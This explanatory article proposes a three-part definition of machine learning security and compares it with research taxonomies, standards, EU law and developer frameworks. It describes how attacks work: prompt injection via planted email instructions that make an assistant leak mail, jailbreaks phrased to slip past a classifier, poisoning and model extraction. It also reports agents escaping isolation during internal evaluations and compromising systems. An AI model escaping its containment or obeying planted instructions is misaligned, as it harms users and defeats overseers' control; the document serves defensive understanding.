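# Defining security for machine learning systems: behaviour, information security and safeguards against exploitation

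## What it means for a machine learning system to be secure

In machine learning, a computer works out a program's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Such software filters spam, reads medical scans, writes computer code and answers questions in ordinary language. Machine learning security is the study of how people attack this software and how its makers can defend it. Attackers may want to make a system misbehave, steal it or the data behind it, or use its abilities to cause harm. The field is difficult in large part because nobody wrote the rules the software follows. It takes most of its vocabulary from older computer security.

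### Models, weights and systems

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of attacks and defences, writes it as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is a list of numbers, often very long. Training is the search for values of θ that bring the model's outputs close to the right answers in a set of examples, and the resulting values are called the weights. Once the model is in use, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model computes outputs for inputs that were not in its training examples. A language model works the same way, with text as its input and output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or change it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

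A machine learning system is the model together with the software, data, hardware, accounts and people through which a company builds and uses it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists eight kinds of asset that an attacker might want: inputs, outputs, explanations attached to outputs, datasets, the model's parameters, the criteria for testing and monitoring, test results, and the training settings. Test results are useful to an attacker because they show where the model fails.

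Suppose a company sells an email assistant, a language model that reads a customer's incoming mail, drafts replies and sends them. The company keeps the model's weights on its own servers. A smaller model, a classifier, checks the exchanges between customers and the assistant and blocks dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

### Attackers, weaknesses and policies

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a system's rules. It may lie almost anywhere. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) mentions design, implementation, data handling and the environment in which the system runs. Whether a weakness matters depends on who is attacking, so security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

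At least three sorts of attacker might target the email assistant. A stranger who knows the customer's address can put text in front of the model but has no other access. A customer with a paid account can send the model repeated requests. An employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, may be able to reach the servers that hold the weights. A defence that stops the stranger may not stop the employee. Papernot and colleagues make the same point about a model that detects intrusions on a computer network, where an insider who can inspect the model is a strictly stronger attacker than an eavesdropper who sees only the network traffic.

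A security policy is the set of rules that defines which actions, outputs and flows of information are allowed. An email assistant's policy might let it send mail only as the customer wishes, keep the mailbox's contents from everyone else, forbid anyone to copy the model's weights off the servers, and forbid help with weapons. Without a policy, nobody can determine whether an event is a breach. If the assistant forwards an invoice to an outside accountant, it has done its job if the customer wanted that and leaked a private document if not.

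A system is therefore only ever secure against a particular attacker, under a particular policy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), tells designers to plan for the model's failure, because complete security against adversaries "will never be possible". Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, borrows a more economic view from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. On this view, houses are easy to break into and credit cards are easy to forge, and real-world security means making attacks costly enough that protection and recovery together stay affordable.

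### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that only people with permission can change it, and availability means that people with permission can use it when they need it.

All three apply to machine learning if their definitions are broadened somewhat. For Papernot and colleagues, confidentiality covers the model's structure and parameters, which may be valuable property, and its training data, such as the patient records used to train a diagnostic model. An attacker can sometimes learn about those records without breaking in. In membership inference, the attacker works out from the model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. An attack on availability keeps users from getting meaningful outputs, for instance by flooding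 the email assistant with so much traffic that customers cannot reach it.

Applying the concept of integrity to machine learning stretches its traditional meaning. Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change what a model learns, fits that meaning well enough. But Papernot and colleagues count as an attack on integrity anything that induces outputs of the attacker's choosing. Someone who disguises a malicious program so that a model labels it harmless has found an input that the model gets wrong, without altering the weights, code, data or anything else on the defender's computers. This is the main reason for treating the model's behaviour as a separate subject rather than as one more kind of information to protect.

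Confidentiality, integrity and availability are also coarse categories. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide confidentiality into four degrees. An attacker may be able to read the whole of an asset, read part of it, infer some of its properties indirectly, or only observe whether and how often the system uses it. They also divide integrity into four degrees but leave availability whole, which makes nine capabilities. They add that control over one part of an asset usually gives a weaker kind of control over the whole. In the email assistant example, the stranger decides every word of one email but can only contribute to the model's full input, which also contains the customer's request and the company's own instructions. With a language model, that contribution can be enough for an attack to succeed.

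### A definition in three parts

Fix a security policy, and fix an attacker with stated goals, knowledge, access and resources. A machine learning system is secure against that attacker, under that policy, if it meets three conditions:

1. Behavioural requirements: the model does what the policy requires of it, and nothing that the policy forbids, on every input that the attacker can supply.
2. Information security: the attacker cannot read, alter or make unavailable the data, weights, code and infrastructure that the policy protects.
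3. Exploitation safeguards: measures outside the model's own trained behaviour keep harm within the limits that the policy sets, both when the attacker finds a remaining weakness and when the attacker puts legitimate access to a forbidden use.

The words "every input that the attacker can supply" make the behavioural condition much harder to meet than ordinary accuracy. Papernot and colleagues set out the usual guarantee of learning theory. Let D be the probability distribution from which examples come, and let r(h), the risk of a model h, be its average error on examples from D. Given enough training data, and a training procedure that fits those data well,

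P(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here h* is the best model in the family, ĥ is the model that training produced, and ε and δ are small numbers. In words, training will very probably yield a model whose average error is close to the lowest in the family. But a model can reach 100% accuracy and still be wrong on inputs that have zero probability under D, and an attacker can choose exactly those inputs. If one email in ten million would make the assistant forward the customer's whole mailbox, its average error is negligible, but a stranger who has found that email can send it every day.

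Behavioural requirements and information security define what must never happen, while safeguards limit the damage when it happens anyway. If a system met the first two conditions perfectly, safeguards would be needed for little except catching forbidden uses that no single input reveals, such as a harmful project that a customer splits into many innocent-looking requests. Real systems meet each condition only to some degree, so testers measure how often an attack succeeds and what resources the attacker needs.

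This is a working definition, and published sources divide the subject differently. The closest match is the white paper *Warning Signs*, which, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, separates informational harms, meaning unintended leaks, from behavioural harms and recommends layers of protection such as access controls and monitoring. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The elements they share include the security of the weights and, as a separate item, "deployment mitigations", which cover both changes to the model and limits on access. Terminology also varies, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, lists harmonised terminology among the field's remaining needs.

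### Two meanings of exploitation

In computer security, exploiting a system means using a flaw in it, as the stranger does by tricking the assistant with an email. But people also speak of exploiting a system when someone puts one of its working abilities to bad use, such as a customer who has the assistant write a thousand fluent fraud emails. That customer is using their own account, no weights have been stolen, and the software is working. *AI Security Map* (2025), which charts the harms that attacks on AI can do to people and society, notes that misuse can cause harm even when the system's security properties are all intact.

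The difference matters because a company can repair a flaw without taking anything away from honest customers, but they may lose a great deal if it removes an ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, gives the example of training data about pathogens, which help a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. The forum judges that removing all such data would severely degrade the model's usefulness. Developers therefore often keep the ability and try to control who uses it and for what.

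A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. It involves both senses of exploitation, because the attacker uses a flaw in the model's refusals to reach an ability and then misuses that ability. The definition includes both because safeguards have to deal with each kind.

### Why refusals and filters fall on different sides

The email assistant's model is trained to refuse a customer's request for help with a weapon, and the classifier blocks the request. These look much alike to the customer, but the definition treats the refusal as part of the model's behaviour and the classifier as a safeguard, because the refusal is in the model's weights and the classifier is a separate program. Anyone who can change the weights can change the refusal, while fine-tuning the assistant leaves the classifier as it was. If someone steals the weights, the copy keeps the trained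 refusals, at least until the thief trains them out, but it does not include the classifier, which remains on the company's servers.

The Frontier Model Forum makes roughly the same distinction. It puts training a model to refuse under "behavioral alignment", apart from access control and from "detection and intervention", which includes classifiers. Other documents group these measures together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, for example, lists refusals that withstand jailbreaks alongside usage monitoring and limits on who gets access, all as safeguards against malicious users. That grouping makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the total protection is sufficient, but it is less helpful for finding out whether one layer depends on another. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) does name model alignment separately from blocking safeguards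 and monitoring.

Some measures are harder to classify. A written instruction at the top of the model's input ("never discuss weapons") works only if the model obeys it, so it belongs with behaviour. Unlearning, a form of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, also belongs there because its effects are in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore that knowledge. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals while it runs, counts as a safeguard even though it depends on those signals. A permission check on the server that stores the weights is part of information security, but one that makes the assistant ask before it sends mail to a new address is a safeguard, because it limits what a misled assistant can do.

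Screening classifiers are models too, with weaknesses of their own. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, considers training one language model to spot attacks on another, and observes that somebody then has to secure the screening model against the same attacks. A classifier can be called a safeguard because of its role in the system, even if it performs that role poorly.

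### Six possible effects

A weakness in one component may undermine the others, in which case a company could not rely on assigning each component to a separate team and adding up the results. Each of the three components could affect the other two, so there are six effects to consider. Each cell of the table gives an example of one, as a claim to be tested.

| Weakness in | Effect on behaviour | Effect on information | Effect on safeguards |
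|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | – | A stranger's email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant sends the stranger the customer's private mail. | A customer jailbreaks the assistant, which then words a dangerous answer so that the classifier does not recognise it. |
| Information | An intruder studies a stolen copy of the weights and works out an email that the company's own assistant will obey. | – | A thief runs the stolen copy on a private machine, where no classifier screens the requests. |
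| Safeguards | Monitoring fails to notice repeated attempts, so a customer goes on trying jailbreaks until one works. | With no cap on queries, a rival collects enough answers to copy the model's function. | – |

All of these are plausible. Hidden instructions in an email are a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, warns in *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* that the impact is higher when an assistant has access to email and files. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the underlying problem is that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", something that holds its owner's permissions and that an outsider can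 trick into using them. On this view, a flaw in behaviour can leak any information the assistant has permission to access. Such a flaw can also affect safeguards. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a language model's outputs go directly into the filter that checks them, so anyone who influences the outputs also influences what the filter receives.

Papernot describes two ways that leaked information can affect behaviour. An insider may leak the model, or an attacker may build a substitute by sending the model chosen queries and recording the answers, a technique called model extraction. Either way, the attacker gets a private copy to experiment on, and inputs that fool the copy often fool the original because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes. A stolen copy affects safeguards more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that stolen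 weights could be in use without any of the developer's mitigations, though it reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

Some of the safeguards in the bottom row protect the model while it is still learning. This makes the row the least intuitive, since safeguards are supposed to come into play after something else has gone wrong. Papernot describes one such check for systems that learn continuously. After each batch of new data, the defender tests the updated model on held-out examples and discards the update if performance has changed too much. An attacker must then poison the model slowly, in small steps, whereas without the check one bad batch could be enough.

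This kind of effect has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, breaking one component makes another easier to break, so the same attacker succeeds more often or with fewer resources. In the stronger form, breaking one component also defeats the other. Stealing the weights seems to defeat the classifier in this stronger sense, because a filter on the company's servers cannot screen requests that are never sent there. But this applies only to the stolen copy. The assistant that the company still runs has kept its classifier, and it is less obvious whether the theft has weakened that classifier too.

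Two failures with a shared cause can also look as if one caused the other. For example, an intruder might use one stolen password to copy the weights and switch off the classifier. Information security and safeguards would both have failed, but neither failure would have caused the other. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by deliberately breaking one component and leaving the rest intact, but an investigator after a real break-in has to reconstruct the order of events from the surviving records.

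## How researchers, standards and laws define AI security

The three-part definition is a proposal, and one way to check it is to compare it with published definitions. These show which failures researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have thought worth naming, and where careful writers classify the same event differently. They cannot prove that a weakness in one component undermines another.

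### From spam filters to general-purpose models

Early work on the subject had spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. In 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Four years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, developed it into a scheme with three axes:

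- Influence: a causative attack tampers with training data to change what the model learns, while an exploratory attack leaves the model alone and looks for inputs that it gets wrong.
- Security violation: an attack on integrity gets something harmful past the model, while an attack on availability makes the model block things that are harmless.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular message or file, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any of a broad class.

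Each of the three axes has two options, which makes eight classes of attack. In one of the paper's examples of a causative attack on integrity, a spammer plans to advertise watches with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some filters record which words a message contains but ignore their order. The spammer can first send such a filter an innocent message made of nearly the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter retrains on that message as legitimate mail, it may later let the advertisement through. A merchant who wants a network defence to block a rival's sales traffic is attacking availability instead.

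This scheme's two security goals are to keep attackers away from a system's assets and to stop them from disrupting normal operation. Neither requires the model or its training data to be kept secret. That makes sense for a spam filter, which is there to protect something else. Under the three-part definition, the filter is both a safeguard for the mail system and a model with its own behavioural requirements, so a single mistake by the filter is a failure of both safeguard and behaviour.

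Papernot and colleagues filled the gap in 2016 by making the confidentiality of the model and its training data a goal in its own right. They also looked for attacks at every stage of the system, from the sensors that collect data to the action somebody takes on the model's output. Their defences included fairness and explanations of outputs. But they excluded the wider effects of AI on the safety of society, so their account has no obvious place for a model that works as intended but that somebody uses to do harm.

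These schemes suited models that did one bounded job inside a larger system. According to Gekker and colleagues, the meaning of "AI security" began to widen with the large language models that appeared from 2020 onwards, which write code, support many parts of an organisation at once and act with growing autonomy. Their July 2026 definition covers everything that arises where cybersecurity and AI meet. It includes guarding model weights, judging whether models add to the risk of cyberattacks, setting standards, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running commands or sending mail) that may be malicious. This describes a field of work rather than a property of a system, so nobody could use it to test a product.

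In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff define security as a property of an AI system. A system is secure if it stays resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their definition covers behaviour because they count the system's critical functions as assets, along with its weights and data. For chatbots, they treat jailbreaks, prompt injection and deliberate misuse for disinformation as security matters. They place only some safeguards under security, listing access control as a security tool but content filters as a safety tool, alongside training methods that align a model with human values.

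### Standards and European law

In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. For predictive models, it covers evasion (inputs crafted to produce a wrong answer), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For models that generate text or images, it adds attacks through suppliers, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. The networking company Cisco, which co-wrote the update, says the previous edition grouped attacks on predictive models under three aims: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy.

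Adding misuse matters because misuse can cause harm while leaving all three traditional properties intact. The taxonomy also pairs each kind of attack with mitigations and their known limits. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides, so it does not specify how much protection is enough for a company.

In December 2025 the European standards organisation ETSI issued *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a set of baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Its scope statement, reproduced in the catalogue of the Estonian standards body EVS, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and expressly includes generative AI. Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes the standard's thirteen principles, which are grouped into five phases from secure design to the end of a system's life. The threats it lists include poisoning, prompt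 injection and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. The standard therefore starts from information security and treats the model's behaviour mainly as something an attacker might manipulate.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants. It requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness here mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity means resisting "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. The article calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered components or inputs designed to cause mistakes, as well as attacks on confidentiality.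 Misleading inputs therefore count as a cybersecurity problem in European law, even if the attacker never breaks into the provider's computers. It is less clear how "unauthorised third parties" applies to a paying customer who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Those that pose "systemic risk" carry extra duties, which have applied since August 2025. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that spells out these duties. Its safety and security chapter has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations. Safety mitigations include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and releasing access in stages. Security mitigations protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and unauthorised access.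 Signing the code is voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk. A company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

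### What developers promise in their own frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Sixteen companies made commitments about these frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and others joined later. Twelve had published frameworks by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

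The study describes the ideal framework as a series of if-then rules. If a measure of risk crosses a threshold, usually because a model has gained a dangerous ability, the company's controls must reach a matching level. There are three kinds of controls. Containment measures are information security controls that prevent outsiders from stealing the model and the model from copying itself elsewhere. Deployment measures use further training, filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. Assurance processes provide evidence of a system's safety when the other controls are not enough, especially when the concern is that people could lose control of it.

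OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that the study graded, shows how the parts fit together:

1. The company chooses which risks to track. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
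2. It sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if a full generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.
3. It tests the model with several methods meant to draw out the most the model can do. The study gave this part 90%, because a weak test could miss an ability that a determined attacker would find.
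4. For a model at the High level, it describes security controls in detail and calls for independent security audits. Against misuse, it sets three aims: resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring that detects harmful use, and access restricted to trusted users.
5. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development. It gives less detail about security at this level and does not discuss withdrawing a model that is already in use.

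The fourth step contains all three components. Resistance to jailbreaks is at least partly a behavioural requirement, the security controls are information security, and monitoring and access limits are safeguards. A company that followed this rule could not use good filters to excuse leaving its weights unprotected. But the framework presents the measures against misuse as "potential safeguards" rather than firm commitments, and it does not state how much containment would be sufficient. It also allows the company to judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparing them with those of competitors.

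Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each framework received a score between 0 and 100% on each criterion. One researcher initially scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

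Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the industry's best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The grades for containment, which cover information security, and for deployment measures, which cover safeguards against misuse, are more relevant here. Containment scores ranged from 0 to 74%. Amazon scored highest because its framework describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the highest score for deployment measures, 40%, while Amazon scored at most 30%. No framework scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, and none proved that its containment or deployment measures would meet the thresholds it set.

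If the components depend on each other, a weighted average can hide an important weakness, because a high score for protecting the model's weights offsets a low score for safeguards. An attacker can choose the weaker side, so the lower score may measure security better than the mean.

The scores apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the written account of test results that its framework had led readers to expect. The scores also depend on whether a commitment is present rather than on its quality, so a threshold set far too high could still earn a good mark. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

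### The definitions side by side

The table compares what each definition or set of rules covers. "Partly" means a component appears only in some forms, or only as a response to particular attacks.

| Source | Behavioural requirements | Information security | Exploitation safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Yes, as wrongly passed or wrongly blocked inputs | Partly: tampering with training data, but not secrecy | No separate component |
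| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, under integrity | Yes | No separate component |
| Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025 | Yes, where an attacker is the cause | Yes | Partly: access control, but filters count as safety |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST), 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly: misuse is a category, with mitigations |
| ETSI, 2025 | Partly, through threats such as prompt injection | Yes | Partly, within its life-cycle requirements |
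| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | Partly: detecting and responding to attacks |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | Partly, mainly for agents | Yes | Yes, including containment of agents |
| Developers' frameworks, as described by Stelling and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Definitions leave out or split up safeguards more often than the other two components. Safeguards appear in full in documents that set out what a company must do, such as the EU code and the developers' frameworks. Researchers classifying attacks need them less. This pattern supports including safeguards in a working definition, but it doesn't show whether they fail independently of the other two components.

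### Whether confidentiality, integrity and availability already cover behaviour

A separate behavioural component may be redundant if integrity is broad enough to include what a model does. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They consider the traditional three properties still the most meaningful way to describe both safety and security. Their notion of integrity covers a system's input data, the model and its outputs, and rules out incorrect, unreliable or harmful answers.

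They make this precise with a predicate, a test that returns true or false for each result:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here φ₁ is true if the result is helpful, and φ₂ is true if it is harmless. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a result that fails either test fails φ. A later formal security game uses the same predicate, and an attacker wins by making the system violate it. Under this definition, a jailbroken answer about weapons fails φ₂ and is a breach of integrity like any other.

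An engineer can learn very little from the word "integrity" about what an assistant must do until someone has written the policy φ. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that, for systems with many purposes, no algorithm can define what is correct or useful. For example, a user who asks an assistant about their next meeting might be told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is true but useless. They also observe that, without regulation, the developer decides what counts as truth and ethical behaviour.

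The three-part definition depends on a written policy just as much as the traditional properties do, so the need for a policy is not a reason to prefer either.

The practical argument for a separate component is that engineers protect integrity in the older sense by comparing a file or message with an authorised original, and the answer to a new question has no such original. A company can verify that nobody has altered its model's weights and still not know whether tomorrow's answers will comply with its policy. Using "integrity" for both problems hides the fact that they need different tests.

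### Whether security concerns only intentional harm

Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish safety from security by intent, because a defence that works against accidents can fail against an adversary. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether noise has changed anything. But a checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an adversary who could make the same change to the message as noise would and then compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob.

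In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety prevents a system from harming the world around it, and security protects the system itself from malicious outsiders. They agree that security work usually assumes an adversary and that safety work often does not, but they see this as a difference of emphasis and say adversaries are becoming a larger part of safety too.

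The two approaches often agree, but they differ when a customer has an email assistant write a thousand fraud emails without jailbreaking it. Lin, Sun and Shroff would call this a security matter because the harm is deliberate. Under Qi and colleagues' division, it looks more like a safety problem involving a malicious person, because nobody has damaged or subverted the assistant and the victims are outside it.

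Jailbreaks show what the second approach adds. Qi and colleagues argue that a model's guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure whether or not the resulting answer is useful. They think this matters because the same guardrails may later have to restrain much more capable models. They are replying to critics of jailbreak research, who have argued that a model's instructions for building a bomb are often too naive to be dangerous, so extracting them proves little. The critics still have a point about severity. A broken guardrail and a usable weapon are very different outcomes, so testers should report which one they found.

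Gekker and colleagues use a broader definition, writing that AI security standards should protect systems from unintentional failures as well as intentional attacks. Qi and colleagues warn that disagreement over what "safety" and "security" mean could affect legislation. If researchers campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming these cover security, lawmakers who read the term more narrowly could leave security out. The nuclear industry has long had separate treaties and institutions for accidents and for malicious acts, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently encouraged the two communities to work together more closely.

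Intent helps evaluators choose tests, because they can test for accidents by sampling ordinary inputs but have to search for the worst inputs to test for attacks. Qi and colleagues make a related point: training a model to refuse can substantially reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks defeat it, so evaluators should judge its effects on accidents and attacks separately. When a system is running, however, intent is a poor guide because defenders can see a request but not the motive behind it. If the email assistant sends a private document to a stranger, the company has to stop the next such message before it knows whether a planted instruction or a simple mistake was the cause.

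### Whether the model can be the attacker

Lin, Sun and Shroff list only people and organisations as attackers, such as hackers, criminal groups and malicious insiders. Villa and colleagues explicitly exclude the model, describing security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself". They treat a harmful result as a safety problem if no outsider has interfered with the training data, the model or its inputs. This keeps their formal account simple, since the attacker has a list of capabilities and the system is what those capabilities act on.

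*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and companies, takes the opposite approach by treating the model as an untrusted component that may attack the software confining it. The paper compares this to an operating system, whose core must safely handle any request from a program, even a hostile one. A separate mechanism called a reference monitor checks every action the model proposes against the security policy and blocks forbidden actions before they happen. The response is the same whether the cause is an outsider's trick, an error by the model or a misaligned objective, and a blocked action does not count as a violation.

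This position is a worst-case assumption for design, and it does not require believing that models have hostile intentions. The paper supports it with an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gekker and colleagues also include malicious agents in their definition and list AI attacks on host infrastructure among their priorities. Stelling and colleagues' containment measures are meant to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems, as well as to stop thieves.

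Villa and colleagues' narrower definition, however, has the advantage of keeping security distinct from safety. If every harmful act by a model is an attack, "security" covers most of safety and stops being a useful label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* avoids this by limiting its claim to the points where an agent accesses files, runs commands, sends data or makes lasting changes. It does not cover flattery, invented facts or deceptive behaviour inside the model. A reference monitor can stop the email assistant from sending a document to a stranger, but it offers little protection against bad advice in a reply the assistant is allowed to write.

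The three-part definition can accommodate either view, because it requires a stated attacker but does not require that attacker to be human. Naming the model as the attacker means assuming that it may break its behavioural requirements. All the protection then has to come from information security and safeguards, so a claim that a system is secure against its own model is a claim about those two components alone.

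### What surveys show about usage

There is little evidence about how people in the field use these terms. Gekker and colleagues report that "AI security" can refer either to protecting AI systems from cyberattack or to the effect of advanced AI on national security, and that "control" can refer either to steering AI in general or to a particular set of guardrails. They asked experts to rank a shared taxonomy against other possible work in the field.

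The exercise began with interviews with five experts, out of thirty invited. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then attended a workshop, where they proposed further projects and rated each one for importance from 1 to 5. Another seven experts estimated the effort that each project would take, and researchers counted existing efforts. The team combined the results in a formula:

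cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula adds 1 to the number of existing efforts to count the proposed project itself, so it divides the expected benefit equally among everyone working on the problem. Before averaging, the team converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A shared taxonomy received an average importance of 15.20, far below the 46.89 of the top project, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. The taxonomy did better on cost-effectiveness, where its score of 0.51 was the tenth highest. The published list shows it in ninth place because the team left out a higher-scoring project that already appeared on the importance list.

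The conversion gives a rating of 5 enormous influence. The published average and standard deviations for the taxonomy fit only one set of ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have fallen from 15.20 to 6.20 and the cost-effectiveness score from 0.51 to about 0.21, well outside the top ten. The ranking is thus weak evidence that experts regard terminology as a priority, though six of the ten rated it 4 or 5. Gekker and colleagues caution that the groups were small, that they recruited through professional networks, and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. Several authors also work for companies that sell security services of the kind the paper recommends. The paper discloses this conflict, and independent reviewers were instructed to look for it.

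In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, which Gekker and colleagues cite, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. The figures do not show what these processes examine. A company that only checks where a supplier stores its data could truthfully answer yes, as could one that also tests whether planted instructions can redirect the tool. Gekker and colleagues propose large surveys of how researchers, policymakers and practitioners use the main terms, so that later attempts at a common vocabulary can start from actual usage.

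## What formal models can prove about security

Cryptographers define security as a game with written rules and a winning condition. This avoids the arguments that a definition in words can cause over whether a particular event was a breach. In a standard game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A challenger tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives the result to the attacker, who guesses which message it was. Guessing at random wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus 1/2. The encryption is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

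Cryptographers can't test every possible attacker, so they argue by reduction. They prove that anyone who could win the game could also solve a well-studied problem that mathematicians have failed to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers. Such a proof depends on the problem really being hard and on the game covering what real attackers do. The game doesn't cover bribing an employee for the key, for example.

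### A game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues apply this method to AI, describing a system as two procedures, LEARN and INFER. LEARN turns data into a model over several rounds, so that pre-training, fine-tuning and later training on human ratings can each have their own data and attacker. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The prompt is the user's request, and the context is whatever else the system supplies, such as the company's instructions or a retrieved email. The result may be text or a program for the system to run, so the account also covers agents.

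The predicate φ combines helpfulness (φ₁) and harmlessness (φ₂) and applies to the prompt, context and result together. Leaking a user's data violates φ, as does failing to answer. No program can compute φ, so a tester running the game in practice has to substitute human raters or a classifier, and can measure security only by their ratings.

Four flags record the attacker's access:

- see_model: the attacker can read the model that training produced.
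- inject_learn: the attacker can change the training data in a given round.
- inject_infer: the attacker can choose the context.
- black_box: the attacker can send the model queries and study the results before the final attempt.

In the email assistant example, a thief with the weights has see_model and a customer has black_box. The stranger who sends an email only roughly has inject_infer, because the attacker in this game also always chooses the prompt. A proof of security against that stronger attacker would cover the stranger, but the stranger might be unable to carry out an attack that wins the game.

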